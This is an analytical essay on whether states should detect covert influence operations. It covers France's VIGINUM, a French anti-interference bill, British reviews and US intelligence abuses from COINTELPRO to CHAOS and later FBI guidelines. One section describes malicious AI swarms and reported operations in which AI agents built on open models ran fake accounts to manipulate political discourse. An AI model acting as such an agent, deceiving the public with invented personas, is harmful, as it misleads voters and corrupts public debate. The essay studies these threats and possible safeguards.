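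VIGINUM found four or five large operations, depending on how they are counted. Roche said they had targeted candidates from many parties and had attracted little attention. One of them, which VIGINUM calls Rokh Solis, invented a radical Islamist group to stir up argument about French Muslims. A TikTok account connected with it promoted street actions in Paris, and an X account in the name of a blogger called Sophie promoted posters in Marseille. The operators used several platforms and repeatedly tried to boost their material artificially, but few people saw it before the vote. VIGINUM concluded from technical markers that a foreign actor was involved.

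The case suits the model well because VIGINUM could point to the fake group and the technical markers without entering the argument about Islam, one of the most sensitive subjects in French politics. An office that judged opinions would have had to take part in that argument in the middle of a campaign.

The campaigns' low visibility is harder to interpret. Roche credited it partly to VIGINUM, since the platforms closed reported accounts faster than usual, perhaps because they knew a bulletin was coming out on Friday. A skeptic of the service could reply that the campaigns were weak to begin with, like the data-centre bots that almost nobody noticed. One election is not enough to tell who is right, because nobody knows how far the campaigns would have spread without the service.

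The foreign link test also created a political difficulty. Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked why officials had named the Russian-linked Storm-1516 as the source of a smear against a candidate in Paris, but had named no one for operations against three candidates from his own party. Press reports had traced those operations to Israeli companies. Le Gall suspected that it is easier to accuse a hostile country than a friendly one. Roche answered that VIGINUM already knew Storm-1516's infrastructure, while an unfamiliar operator takes longer to trace. Brillant's figures of six hours and two and a half months support that answer. But a service that has to decide who is foreign will keep facing this suspicion, which will be harder to dispel while a government appointee presides over the announcements.

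Roche raised this problem unprompted. Because the Council of Ministers appoints him, he asked whether he should still be in the chair for the 2027 presidential election, when he expects a much bigger threat. The government has since planned a commission that would receive the findings at each election and inform the public. Its members would come from the three highest French courts outside the Constitutional Council. According to the Conseil d'État, the commission would have no authority over presidential elections, because the constitution requires a special kind of statute to set the rules for them.

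Beaune and Loiseau, who call VIGINUM essential but purely reactive, take a different approach. They propose an election task force on the Canadian model that would bring intelligence services and administrative bodies closer together, with a council of respected figures attached. This could produce earlier warnings, but it would weaken the claim that VIGINUM stands apart from intelligence work, which is one reason French people tolerate it.

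Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency is the nearest foreign counterpart to VIGINUM. Brillant told deputies that only Sweden has an equivalent, and Roche called the Swedish model the most developed and the closest to the French one. Laetitia Saint-Paul, a deputy who co-wrote a report on AI and foreign interference, said the Swedish agency is far better known to its own population than VIGINUM is in France, and asked about its work on prevention. VIGINUM has begun similar work, with podcasts, school textbook pages, a YouTube channel and plans for a training academy. Public education carries much less risk for citizens than detection does because it does not require collecting their posts.

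### A bill without the foreign test

The French government has already proposed using criteria similar to VIGINUM's without requiring a foreign origin, the limit that makes them acceptable to many people. On 26 May 2026 it sent the Conseil d'État a bill against foreign interference in democratic life. The bill would let a judge, at any time of year, order hosting companies to stop the spread of material at the request of a prosecutor or anyone with a legitimate interest. The material would have to contain manifestly inaccurate or misleading factual claims, be spread deliberately and massively by artificial or automated means, and be likely to harm the nation's fundamental interests.

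In its opinion of 16 July, the Conseil d'État observed that the bill does not make the origin of the activity an essential criterion. It suggested a new title because the text does not deal only with foreign interference. It also pointed out that the government's impact study describes no domestic cases, and wrote that if ministers believed domestic risks were real, it was up to them to describe them.

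It did not object to the principle, however. It found the measure proportionate because a judge would decide each case after hearing both sides, and it tightened the text with the government's agreement so that only a serious and imminent threat would qualify. It also provided that a publisher who had not been heard could ask the judge to change or lift the order.

The bill gives VIGINUM no new powers and does not oblige the service to look at French operators, but it weakens the argument for a foreign-only service. Supporters argue that a written definition holds the state to foreign actors. Yet the same government reused most of the definition without the foreign part, two months after Roche had assured deputies that disputes between French people were not a matter for national security officials. Some politicians think the distinction was always artificial, since foreign operators work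 through domestic accounts. The Conseil d'État's doubt was more practical. It warned that false stories spread faster than judges can act, and hardly anyone since 2018 has used the election-time procedure on which the government modelled the new one.

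## The case for covering domestic actors as well

Politicians who consider the distinction between foreign and domestic operations artificial have a serious argument, which people in Britain have taken furthest. They say covert campaigns now work through a country's own citizens, so a service that may pursue only foreigners will miss some of the deception and spend weeks working out where the rest comes from.

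Suppose a landowner in the next county runs the accounts of the 40 invented residents in the town with the data-centre vote, because he wants the project built on his land. Voters see the same posts under the same false names. A service on the French model could spend two and a half months tracing the accounts and would then have to close the file because the landowner is not a foreign actor.

### Campaigns that run through real people

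Some operators hire people who do not realise what they are part of. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described Russian operators using freelance social media managers in this way. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, described a network in France and Spain aimed at audiences in France and seven African countries. Meta traced it to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. They ran patriotic advertisements with no political content, attracted a genuine audience and then slipped political posts into that audience's feeds. About 184,200 accounts followed the network's pages.

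Other operators imitate locals. An Iranian network posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and about 79,400 accounts followed it, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026).

Operators also promote what real people have written. ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, paid to promote genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy. *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), by the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, compares such methods to money laundering. An operator places a story on sites it controls, bots repost it until it looks credible, and then trusted outlets or ordinary users pass it on. In 2023 a false claim spread that Ukrainian refugees had brought bedbugs to France. A French minister later said Russian-linked accounts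 had amplified it, but by then British media, including the BBC, had carried the story.

All of these campaigns had a foreign operator, so VIGINUM's rule would cover them. They show that tracing such campaigns is hard and requires a service to look at citizens, but supporters of the French model can accept both points. Two other arguments for a wider remit are stronger.

One argument for covering domestic actors is that foreign involvement is hard to prove, so a rule that depends on origin works least well against the operators who are best at hiding it. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to act against foreign interference, which is a criminal offence, so someone has to show that a foreign power was behind a post. The Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that this sets a high bar for platforms and the authorities, and asked for an urgent review of the law. Ofcom, which enforces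 the Act, has acknowledged the same difficulty, according to the committee's *Correspondence with Ofcom relating to disinformation* (2026).

The other argument is that people at home run the same kind of operation. Meta applies its test for coordinated inauthentic behaviour to domestic networks too, and its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* devotes a chapter to one in Pakistan that made wide use of AI. Hired campaigns make it even harder to separate domestic operations from foreign ones. In August Meta reported removing more than 1,200 accounts run from Israel, probably for several clients. The operators attacked candidates before the French municipal elections, posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and aimed a few bots at New York's mayoral race. Meta did not name the clients, and some could have been local politicians. Under the French criteria, a French candidate who hired these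 operators would apparently fall within VIGINUM's remit because a foreign actor took part, while one who bought the same service from an agency in Lyon would not.

### The Rycroft Review

Advocates of a wider remit most readily quote a phrase from Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant. The British government asked him in December 2025 to examine foreign money and interference in politics, after a court convicted Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament, of taking bribes to promote Russia's views. In *The Rycroft Review*, Rycroft (2026) found that separate parts of government still handled threats from abroad and threats at home, and called the distinction "almost completely irrelevant in dealing with this problem".

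Rycroft used "this problem" to mean interference by hostile states. He complained that several departments each held part of the job and no senior official was accountable for the whole. He did not propose that the state pursue British operators, and argued instead that a free society has to tolerate an "uncomfortable level" of false information online, particularly when ordinary people produce it. The two foreign bodies he cited as good practice, VIGINUM and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, both look for foreign operations.

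The distinction between foreign and domestic actors divides work among departments and limits what the state may do to its own citizens. Rycroft's criticism of the division of work is convincing, because a single campaign can involve a troll farm abroad, a hired freelancer in London and thousands of real users. But Rycroft's evidence does not bear on the distinction's role in limiting the state, so it could still be valuable for that purpose.

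Rycroft found a gap that a foreign-only service would struggle to close. People had noticed that divisive posts about Scottish independence became less common when Iran's internet went dark, but there was almost no public evidence to show whether foreign interference or something else explained the drop. Finding out would require studying the whole debate, including the Scots taking part. He wanted the government to learn how much hostile activity there was and publish more of what it knew.

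In July the government accepted all of Rycroft's recommendations in its formal response, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *The Rycroft Review* (2026). The government put the Home Office's most senior official in charge of coordinating the defence of democracy. The response covers foreign and state-directed interference but not domestic operators.

### One body to detect, assess and respond

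RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* goes further. Sophie Williams-Dunning, Andy Pryce and Jamie MacColl, researchers and associates at the London defence and security think tank, wrote the commentary in their own names. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had shared the detection of online threats with the Home Office (domestic threats) and the Foreign Office (overseas threats). The abolished department's share included a unit that campaigners had already accused of watching the government's critics.

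The proposal is for one new body, either created by statute or assembled from existing departments. It would detect, assess and respond to threats, and warn the public quickly. It would receive intelligence from the Home Office, the Foreign Office and the intelligence agencies, and give companies and civil society a place to share what they know. The model for this last role is the National Cyber Security Centre. The Foreign Affairs Committee has proposed something similar, a National Counter Disinformation Centre, but the committee's report is about foreign manipulation.

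The RUSI paper also proposes that the body draw on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), which governs British public bodies' use of covert surveillance and undercover sources. The paper does not specify which powers, but it notes that threats spread through closed groups as well as open ones, and officials would need covert methods to get into a closed group. VIGINUM reads public posts in bulk and is not allowed to enter closed groups covertly.

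RIPA does restrict surveillance. For the less intrusive kinds, an authorising officer must judge that the operation is proportionate and necessary for a purpose on a statutory list, such as national security or preventing crime or disorder. Protecting public trust is not on the list. Rycroft notes that the most intrusive kind requires a suspected offence likely to bring at least three years in prison. These rules would protect someone the body wanted to follow covertly, but they would do little for the 4,000 people whose public posts it had collected. The commentary proposes no limit on how long the body could keep those posts, no independent overseer and no way for a citizen to complain.

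### Swarms and the Observatory

AI agents strengthen the argument about proof. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five features. Its agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

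A swarm of AI-run accounts can create a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members reach their views independently. A swarm can put the same idea to many communities in the language each one uses, so that a conservative farmer and a student activist both seem to have arrived at it on their own.

According to the paper, domestic politicians and parties are now major sources of disinformation, so its remedies cover parties, campaigns, officeholders and their contractors. Open AI models also remove some of the evidence that investigators have used to establish origin, because no company sees the instructions when an operator runs an open model on its own computers. OpenAI could link the data-centre posts to China partly because it saw the instructions that users typed in Chinese.

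By September 2026 there was some evidence that such campaigns were in use. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by ChinaTechNews.com, reported that operators in China, Iran and Israel had released hundreds of agents built on Chinese open models. The agents opened fake accounts, wrote the posts and coordinated them. American officials described the campaigns as crude and as among the first in which agents had handled every stage. The agents clearly worked across platforms with little supervision, but the report contains less evidence that they adapted to their audience as a swarm would.

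In one domestic case, IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran AI accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A co-founder told the New York Times that the work was defensive research, that about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the company had bought were operational, and that they had not been very successful, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. If the company's explanation is wrong, this is the sort of operation that a service in Israel limited to foreign actors could not act against.

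Meta's evidence on detection is more reassuring. All the covert networks in its August report used generative AI in some form, yet the company still found them through their behaviour, technical traces and connections. DiResta (2026) stresses in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether such campaigns change opinions remains an open question.

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms, rather than a ministry, run detectors continuously on live traffic, under legal mandate and with public audits. An AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, would standardise the evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. National regulators could then act on the reports under their own laws, and an impartial international body could investigate serious cross-border cases. The reports would let outsiders check a government's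 claim that it was under attack, which is hard to do in Britain now.

The paper proposes more safeguards than the RUSI commentary. Companies would have to tell users promptly when a detector flagged their accounts, so that users could contest mistakes. The Observatory would take only narrowly defined, "privacy-preserving" data, and outside researchers would need vetting before they analysed it. If a government used its own AI agents to rebut a campaign, it would have to label them, publish its criteria and accept independent oversight. The authors consider these agents the most dangerous of their remedies, because a government could use them to suppress dissent.

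But they do not explain what makes data privacy-preserving, how long a platform should store the traffic it scans, or whether police could ask for the list of flagged accounts. They also expect governments to launch the Observatory, but do not explain how it would stay impartial about those governments' claims. For the 260 genuine residents in the town, a notice that software had flagged them would be a real improvement on never finding out, but it would not remove them from the database.

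### A remit with no natural limit

A remit to protect social cohesion or public trust lacks even the clear limit that a foreign-only remit has, because almost any effective political argument damages somebody's trust in something. An opposition party that says the health service is collapsing wants voters to trust the government less. Strikes and protest marches strain cohesion, sometimes deliberately.

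The RUSI definition shows how wide such a remit could become. It covers "inauthentic or inaccurate" information that adversary states, commercial operators or "political actors" artificially promote, so inaccurate information can qualify even if it comes from a real account. An opposition party that paid to advertise a wrong figure for hospital waiting times could qualify, and the body judging the figure would be part of the government the party was trying to defeat.

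The paper's main example has the same difficulty. After a stabbing in Belfast in the summer of 2026, false claims and calls to action spread online, and violence followed. The paper names Elon Musk and the far-right activist Tommy Robinson among those who amplified the material. Both are public figures with real followers. Police can already investigate incitement, so a new body would add most where the speech was lawful. Mistaking real users for fake ones would also affect political movements. A unit that acted on the viral bot claims Graphika checked would probably have been studying real supporters of AfD, MAGA and Reform UK.

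The best reply is to test for conduct instead of harm, as Meta does. The state would look for people who run networks of invented identities to deceive the public, whatever their nationality and whatever the posts say. This test would limit a domestic remit too. The remit would cover the landowner with 40 imaginary neighbours, but not the 260 residents who copied a sentence they agreed with or anyone speaking under their own name, however false or inflammatory the speech. The law would also need a minimum scale, so that it did not reach a whistleblower with a pseudonym or a teenager with two accounts.

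This version is much easier to defend than the one RUSI published, but its supporters would have to give up the Belfast case. They would also have to accept that a state unit should not deal with the most influential domestic voices, who do not need fake accounts.

It also leaves the risk of partisan case selection, which wording cannot remove. Parties and campaign groups do use deceptive accounts, and a unit with limited staff has to choose which network to investigate first. In the month before an election, ministers would benefit if it chose the opposition's. A foreign-only rule makes that choice unlawful unless someone can point to a foreign link. Under a domestic remit, protection against this would depend on who appoints the head of the unit and who can see the cases it declined to pursue, and the RUSI paper addresses neither.

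## How American domestic intelligence outgrew its purpose, 1956–1976

Supporters of the three positions disagree about what happens to an office that looks for hidden influence once it has run for a few years. Those who want the state to stay out expect the office to expand into lawful politics. The others think a good definition of its targets can prevent this, whether it covers only foreigners or anyone who runs fake accounts.

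The fullest evidence comes from the United States, where a Senate select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, investigated in 1975 and 1976 what intelligence agencies had done to the country's own citizens. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) described "a consistent pattern" in which agencies started with limited goals, such as identifying foreign spies, and came to collect information on lawful activity. Because the senators were looking for abuse, their findings don't show how often such programmes go wrong. But the committee had many of the agencies' own documents and could question the officials, so it could work out why each programme grew.

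In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone limited the Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the FBI, to investigating illegal conduct, whatever a person's opinions. This clear rule lasted little more than a decade. In the mid-1930s President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the FBI to investigate "subversive activities", which could include legal conduct. He had some reason to worry, since Nazi Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all ran intelligence operations in the United States. But the Church Committee found that no president from Roosevelt to Kennedy defined "subversive" in such directives.

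### The search for communist infiltration

In 1941 the FBI began to investigate the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) after 15 black mess attendants protested against racial discrimination in the Navy. The stated purpose was to find out whether communists had infiltrated the NAACP. Within the first year the FBI reported a "strong tendency" in the organisation to "steer clear of Communist activities". It never found evidence to the contrary, but continued the investigation for at least 25 years.

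During that time, agents and informants recorded the NAACP's ordinary political work. The New York office wrote a 137-page report on its officers, its convention and its stand against communism. An informant in Seattle reported on a meeting that gathered signatures for a petition to President Eisenhower. The FBI also sent the White House reports on a civil-rights delegation's plans to visit senators in 1956 and, later, on what happened at several of the meetings. As late as 1966, agents got membership figures by telephoning a branch and pretending they wanted to join.

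The FBI was looking for secret communist influence in the NAACP, a lawful organisation, and could do so only by studying the organisation itself. The NAACP's opposition to communism did not end the investigation, because communists might always try again to gain influence there.

Suspicion also spread from one group to the next. In 1969 informants covered a public debate on anti-ballistic missiles with Defense Department officials at a Virginia high school. The FBI had apparently opened the case because a communist newspaper mentioned the meeting. In 1974 informants reported on a conference about amnesty for Vietnam veterans because another group, which was suspected of communist or foreign influence, might try to control it. An analyst who starts from a hostile account and looks at everyone who shares its material spreads suspicion in a similar way. In the town with the data-centre vote,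 this method would lead from the foreign office to the 260 residents who copied the sentence.

### From watching to disrupting

In August 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a formal programme to act on the intelligence it had collected. The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) traces the programme partly to frustration with the Supreme Court, which had made it almost impossible to prosecute Communist Party members under the Smith Act, a law against advocating the overthrow of the government. The FBI also had evidence that the party had been involved in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s. It decided to use methods against the party that it had used against foreign agents in wartime.

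Until 1960 the targets were Communist Party members. In March of that year FBI headquarters told field offices to stop communists from infiltrating mass organisations, which ranged from the NAACP to a local scout troop. The FBI was soon targeting people it believed were under communist influence, such as Martin Luther King Jr., and then people who shared a position with communists, such as support for school integration.

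Four more programmes followed. One (1961–1969) targeted the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist party, although the FBI had no evidence that it was involved in espionage. In proposing the programme, the FBI objected, among other things, that the party ran candidates for public office. The programme against "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" (1967–1971) included King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference. Its supervisor admitted that it covered many groups that were not black nationalist but "were in fact primarily black". Nobody at the FBI could define the target of the last programme, the "New Left" (1968–1971), except as "more or less an attitude". The FBI approved 2,370 actions in all, more than half of them against the Communist Party.

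The programme against "White Hate" groups (1964–1971) mostly avoided this expansion. The FBI listed 17 Ku Klux Klan organisations and nine others, and with few exceptions it kept to them. It attributed this to excellent information from informants inside the groups. The example suggests that expansion is not inevitable when officials name their targets and know them well. A list alone was not enough, though, because the black nationalist programme also started with named groups, and its supervisors did not intend the list to exclude others.

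The FBI's COINTELPRO program countered speech as well as monitoring it. FBI staff wrote anonymous letters accusing activists of infidelity, and one field office reported that its letter had "contributed very strongly" to the end of a marriage. They planted articles about Martin Luther King Jr. and gave friendly reporters material on the Poor People's Campaign, his anti-poverty movement, on condition that "the Bureau must not be revealed as the source". They sent out false notices that protests were cancelled. They mailed King a tape recorded by microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. In Chicago, the FBI sent a street gang leader an anonymous letter saying that the Black Panthers supposedly had "a hit out for you", hoping he would retaliate.

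Most of this would count as an influence operation today. The FBI had studied covert propaganda as an enemy technique, and its officials then adopted it themselves. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, testified that the methods had been "brought home against any organization against which we were targeted".

Outsiders learned little of this at the time. Some attorneys general and the Cabinet heard hints of the communist and Klan programmes, but none is on record as asking for more information. The FBI ended the four remaining programmes in April 1971, under threat of public exposure, but allowed case-by-case exceptions. When the committee asked about later actions, the FBI first said it had found none and then produced two. The committee's staff found a third.

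### Operation CHAOS

In August 1967 the CIA set up a unit to find out for President Lyndon Johnson whether foreigners were behind the protests and riots in American cities. The unit, later called Operation CHAOS, is the closest American precedent for a foreign-only detection service. The law gave the CIA no internal security functions, and the unit's stated job was to look for foreign contacts with American dissidents.

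*Special Operations Group*, a chapter from the Rockefeller Commission's presidential inquiry into the CIA, traces the agency's findings on foreign influence over domestic dissent. In November 1967 the CIA told President Johnson that it had little evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement and none of significant foreign funding. In 1968 its analysts concluded that student radicalism came from alienation at home. Reports in June 1969, June 1970 and January 1971 also found no foreign control.

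Each time, the White House took the answer to mean that the CIA had not looked hard enough. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, an aide to President Richard Nixon, gave the agency ten days to explain the gaps in its coverage. The White House also said that "foreign Communist support" should be "liberally construed", according to the Church Committee. That October the unit, which had mostly relied on other offices' reports, began to recruit its own agents. It eventually had 52 staff, an index of about 300,000 names of people and organisations, and separate files on about 7,200 Americans.

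The CIA's search for foreign contacts produced domestic files because the agency could not tell in advance which Americans had such contacts. One official explained that "one has to know whether each and every one of these persons" had a foreign connection. The Rockefeller Commission agreed that nobody could have investigated this properly without collecting information about Americans. France's VIGINUM has the same difficulty.

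The unit also broadened what it counted as a foreign connection. CIA stations abroad were told that even casual contact with foreigners, "based merely on mutual interest", was grounds for suspecting an opponent of the Vietnam War. The unit opened a file on Grove Press, apparently because the company had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow. Analysts also clipped reviews of a sexually explicit film the company had produced. A related CIA project sent recruits into the American left to build credentials for missions abroad. CHAOS received their reports too, including one about the inner workings of a congressional campaign.

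In 1971 members of a group of 14 middle managers at the CIA wrote two memoranda questioning whether the project was proper. But in November 1972 the inspector general's staff could not see the project's files, and there is no sign that anyone ever asked the agency's general counsel about it. The unit shrank only when the protests subsided. A new director, William Colby, restricted it to collection abroad in August 1973, and it closed in 1974.

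Through CHAOS, the CIA at least gave presidents an accurate answer they did not want, which lends some support to the view that a professional service can resist political pressure over its findings. But the pressure did lead the agency to watch more Americans. An honest negative finding protects citizens only if the investigation then ends.

### MINARET, SHAMROCK and the Army's files

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran a similar search. Since the early 1960s other agencies had given it "watch lists" of names to look for in international traffic, at first to follow travel to Cuba and protect the president. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* dates the main effort against citizens to October 1967, when the Army asked for evidence that foreign governments were influencing peace and "Black Power" groups.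 A senior NSA official called the request "unprecedented".

In July 1969 the NSA gave the programme a charter and the code name MINARET. The charter covered foreign influence on American groups, but also Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", without the foreign link that had been required less than two years earlier.

About 1,200 American names appeared on the NSA's civil-disturbance list between 1967 and 1973, and the FBI had supplied roughly 950 of them. NSA staff sent out about 2,000 reports based on the list. The staff came across a peace concert, a mention of a senator's wife and a pro-war activist's invitations to speakers, but the Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control. Justice Department lawyers learned of the lists in 1973, when they asked about possible surveillance for a criminal prosecution. The attorney general questioned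 whether the lists were legal, and the NSA stopped using them.

The NSA could also search telegrams for names on the lists, including those of American protesters. It got the telegrams through SHAMROCK, an operation the Army began in August 1945 to collect foreign governments' messages. The three main telegraph companies handed over copies of international telegrams, and two of them supplied almost everything they carried. The companies' lawyers had warned that this would be illegal in peacetime, so the companies asked for official assurances in the early years, but there is no evidence that they asked again after 1949. In later years NSA analysts read about 150,000 messages a month. The operation lasted until May 1975.

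The Army's surveillance of civilians was less about foreign influence. It began in 1965 in response to urban riots and had more than 1,000 investigators by 1970, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, exposed it in *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. He counted 1,500 plainclothes agents in 300 offices, as quoted in History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past*.

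The Army wanted to know where disorder might break out, but its collection plan grew to include prominent people who were "friendly" with the leaders of a disturbance or sympathetic to their plans. By 1971 the Army had files on about 100,000 Americans, among them the singer Joan Baez, Congressman Abner Mikva and a chiropractor. Agents attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they suspected a local dissident might be there. Pyle later advised the Senate subcommittee that investigated the programme. The Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against it, *Laird v. Tatum*.

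### Why the programmes grew

Huston, who had pressed the CIA for more information on the protesters, later told the Church Committee that the danger was a gradual slide. Officials would start with "the kid with a bomb", go on to a young person carrying a picket sign, and end with one whose bumper sticker supported the other candidate.

Vague labels made those steps easy. In 1967 a member of a national commission on the riots asked the FBI how many militants there were. The FBI responded by building a "rabble rouser" index, and its definition of a rabble rouser eventually included "a demagogue". Robert Jackson, the attorney general in 1940, had warned that "subversive" had no fixed legal standard, unlike murder or larceny, and that people in office tend to consider anyone who wants to replace them subversive.

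Officials did not have to justify continuing these operations, either. The FBI began investigating the Socialist Workers Party in 1940 and was still doing so in 1976, although it admitted the party had committed no crimes. The CIA did not put CHAOS through the annual review that most of its clandestine programmes went through. When the FBI's New York office concluded that an adviser to King was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to continue because there was no "substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist", a standard he could not have met just by obeying the law.

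Presidents of both parties asked for political information. Roosevelt had the FBI record the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Eisenhower received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's social contacts with foreign officials. Johnson asked the FBI to compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party line, and to run checks on the staff of his opponent, Barry Goldwater. Nixon's wiretaps produced personal and political information about people including a Supreme Court justice. Presidents did not always need to give a direct order. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA from 1966 to 1973, testified that when a president keeps asking how an inquiry is going, the director feels he must find a way to do better.

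Once an agency had a file, other agencies found uses for it. CHAOS sent more than 3,000 memoranda to the FBI. The FBI gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a list of over 2,000 groups and individuals, hoping that tax examinations would "deal a blow to dissident elements". A secret IRS unit later targeted more than 10,000 people and groups for their politics. COINTELPRO depended on earlier investigations, because agents who had studied a group knew which marriages and rivalries to attack.

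Few officials asked whether the domestic intelligence programs were legal. Sullivan testified that in ten years he had never heard anyone, himself included, raise the question. Some officials who knew the law saw it as a reason for secrecy. CIA officers who opened Americans' mail knew it was a crime and worried about the "flap potential" if it came out.

The broadest programmes achieved little. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that only 1.3 per cent of some 17,500 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. The FBI objected that the estimate left out investigations of groups. The committee found some successes, including an informant who revealed a plan to ambush police officers. It therefore did not recommend abolishing domestic intelligence, but wanted the FBI to investigate conduct instead of ideas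 and associations.

Advocates of a domestic remit with a conduct test can claim some support from this. But the committee was returning to Stone's rule, and by "conduct" it essentially meant crimes, including spying and terrorist violence. The landowner with 40 invented neighbours may not have broken any law. A unit that could pursue him would have a wider remit than the one the committee thought safe.

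### How far the comparison holds

Today's detection tools mostly read what people have published, so they don't require the worst intrusions of the 1960s, such as opening letters, breaking into offices or joining church groups under false pretences. But a file made from public material can still do harm. Much of what CHAOS held was news clippings and FBI reports, and in 1973 the tax authorities began to index names wholesale from newspaper articles, along with other sources, until their computer listed more than 465,000 Americans. Using public posts also removes an obstacle, because reading them is usually legal, whereas officials had to hide the mail opening.

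Automation makes collection take much less work. CHAOS had a backlog it could not process, and its analysts were so rushed that they indexed every name they came across. An informant in one anti-war group needed 18 months to report nearly 1,000 names, whereas a keyword search could collect the town's 4,000 accounts in minutes. Software could also discard the film reviews, record every search and delete posts on a fixed date, if the law required it and someone outside could check. NSA staff kept MINARET reports out of the agency's permanent files to limit who knew about them, which would be harder to do with an automatic log.

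There are also more real foreign campaigns to find now. CHAOS searched for foreign control for years without finding it, while platforms and VIGINUM have documented many campaigns. A service that regularly finds what it is looking for has less reason to stretch its definitions, but also less reason to stop. The FBI, too, had started from a real threat, Soviet espionage.

Legal differences weaken the comparison most. In the 1960s Congress had not defined the FBI's domestic intelligence work, and the NSA existed only under a top-secret directive. VIGINUM works under a published decree and has outside reviewers, and American agencies now have rules they lacked then.

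The CIA had a legal limit, but it worked only some of the time. In March 1968 Helms rejected a proposal to put agents inside American peace and Black Power groups because he thought it exceeded the agency's authority and would eventually become public. In April 1971 CHAOS sent an agent to Washington to get close to the organisers of the May Day anti-war demonstrations. Helms testified that he had not known about it.

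## Whether the rules written after 1976 held

Between 1974 and 1985, Congress, the Justice Department and federal judges set many of the written limits that American police and intelligence agencies had lacked. Anyone willing to let the state look for influence operations is relying on rules like these. Several of the American rules are about fifty years old, long enough to judge how well they have held.

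### The FBI's guidelines

Edward Levi, President Gerald Ford's attorney general, issued the first guidelines for FBI domestic security work in April 1976. They required officials to have certain facts about a person or group, called a factual predicate, before opening an investigation. For a full investigation, agents needed "specific and articulable facts giving reason to believe" that the target was or might be involved in force or violence. Under that test the FBI could not have opened a full investigation of a resident for posting about the data centre, even if a foreign office had written the sentence the resident copied.

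The FBI's domestic security caseload fell sharply, but mostly before the guidelines took effect in April 1976. The bureau had 21,414 such investigations in July 1973 and 4,868 in March 1976. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) attributes this fall to the guidelines, but exposure of the old programmes by Congress and the press probably did more to cause it. The caseload kept falling afterwards. The GAO's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Conduct of Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977) credited the guidelines and the Justice Department's reviews with a "vital role", and in 1978 the FBI's director, William Webster, said the bureau was "practically out of the domestic security field".

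Congress never made the guidelines law. The Church Committee had proposed a legislative charter for the FBI, and Webster and a later attorney general supported the idea, but Congress did not pass one because the guidelines seemed enough. Any attorney general could therefore rewrite the guidelines alone, and an agent who broke them normally risked only internal discipline.

William French Smith rewrote Levi's rules in March 1983. Some members of Congress thought the rules restricted the FBI too much in fighting terrorism, and a Senate subcommittee recommended dropping the requirement of a suspected crime. Smith kept that requirement but lowered the standard of evidence. Agents now needed facts that "reasonably" indicated a group was pursuing political goals through violent crime, but not specific facts about a past, present or future offence. Smith also allowed low-level monitoring of dormant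 groups, but he forbade investigations based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects. That ban has lasted, though the word "solely" leaves room for an investigation based mostly on speech.

A case from the same month shows how agents could get around the domestic rules. The Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador (CISPES) was an American group that opposed the Reagan administration's policy in Central America. The FBI had already investigated it as a possible unregistered foreign agent and closed the case. After an informant linked the group to international terrorism, the FBI opened a new investigation under its separate, classified guidelines for foreign counterintelligence. Headquarters told field offices to treat each of about 180 chapters as a subject.

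The FBI found nothing to support the informant's claims and closed the case in 1985. The public heard about it in 1988, when a legal organisation released documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. An internal inquiry found 31 breaches of the guidelines and concluded that nobody had checked the informant's background. William Sessions, by then the director, told senators that the investigation "should never have been initiated". The alleged foreign link gave agents a reason to watch Americans, whereas the French rule treats the lack of a foreign link as a reason to stop.

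Auditors later reviewed the FBI's international terrorism cases as a whole. Of 18,144 cases opened between January 1982 and June 1988, 38 per cent concerned American citizens or permanent residents. The FBI closed about two-thirds of its investigations because it found no evidence of terrorism. In nearly half it had indexed information about people who were not under investigation, just as a search of the town would index information about the 260 residents. The auditors could not see the full files, so they could not judge whether the FBI had violated anyone's rights.

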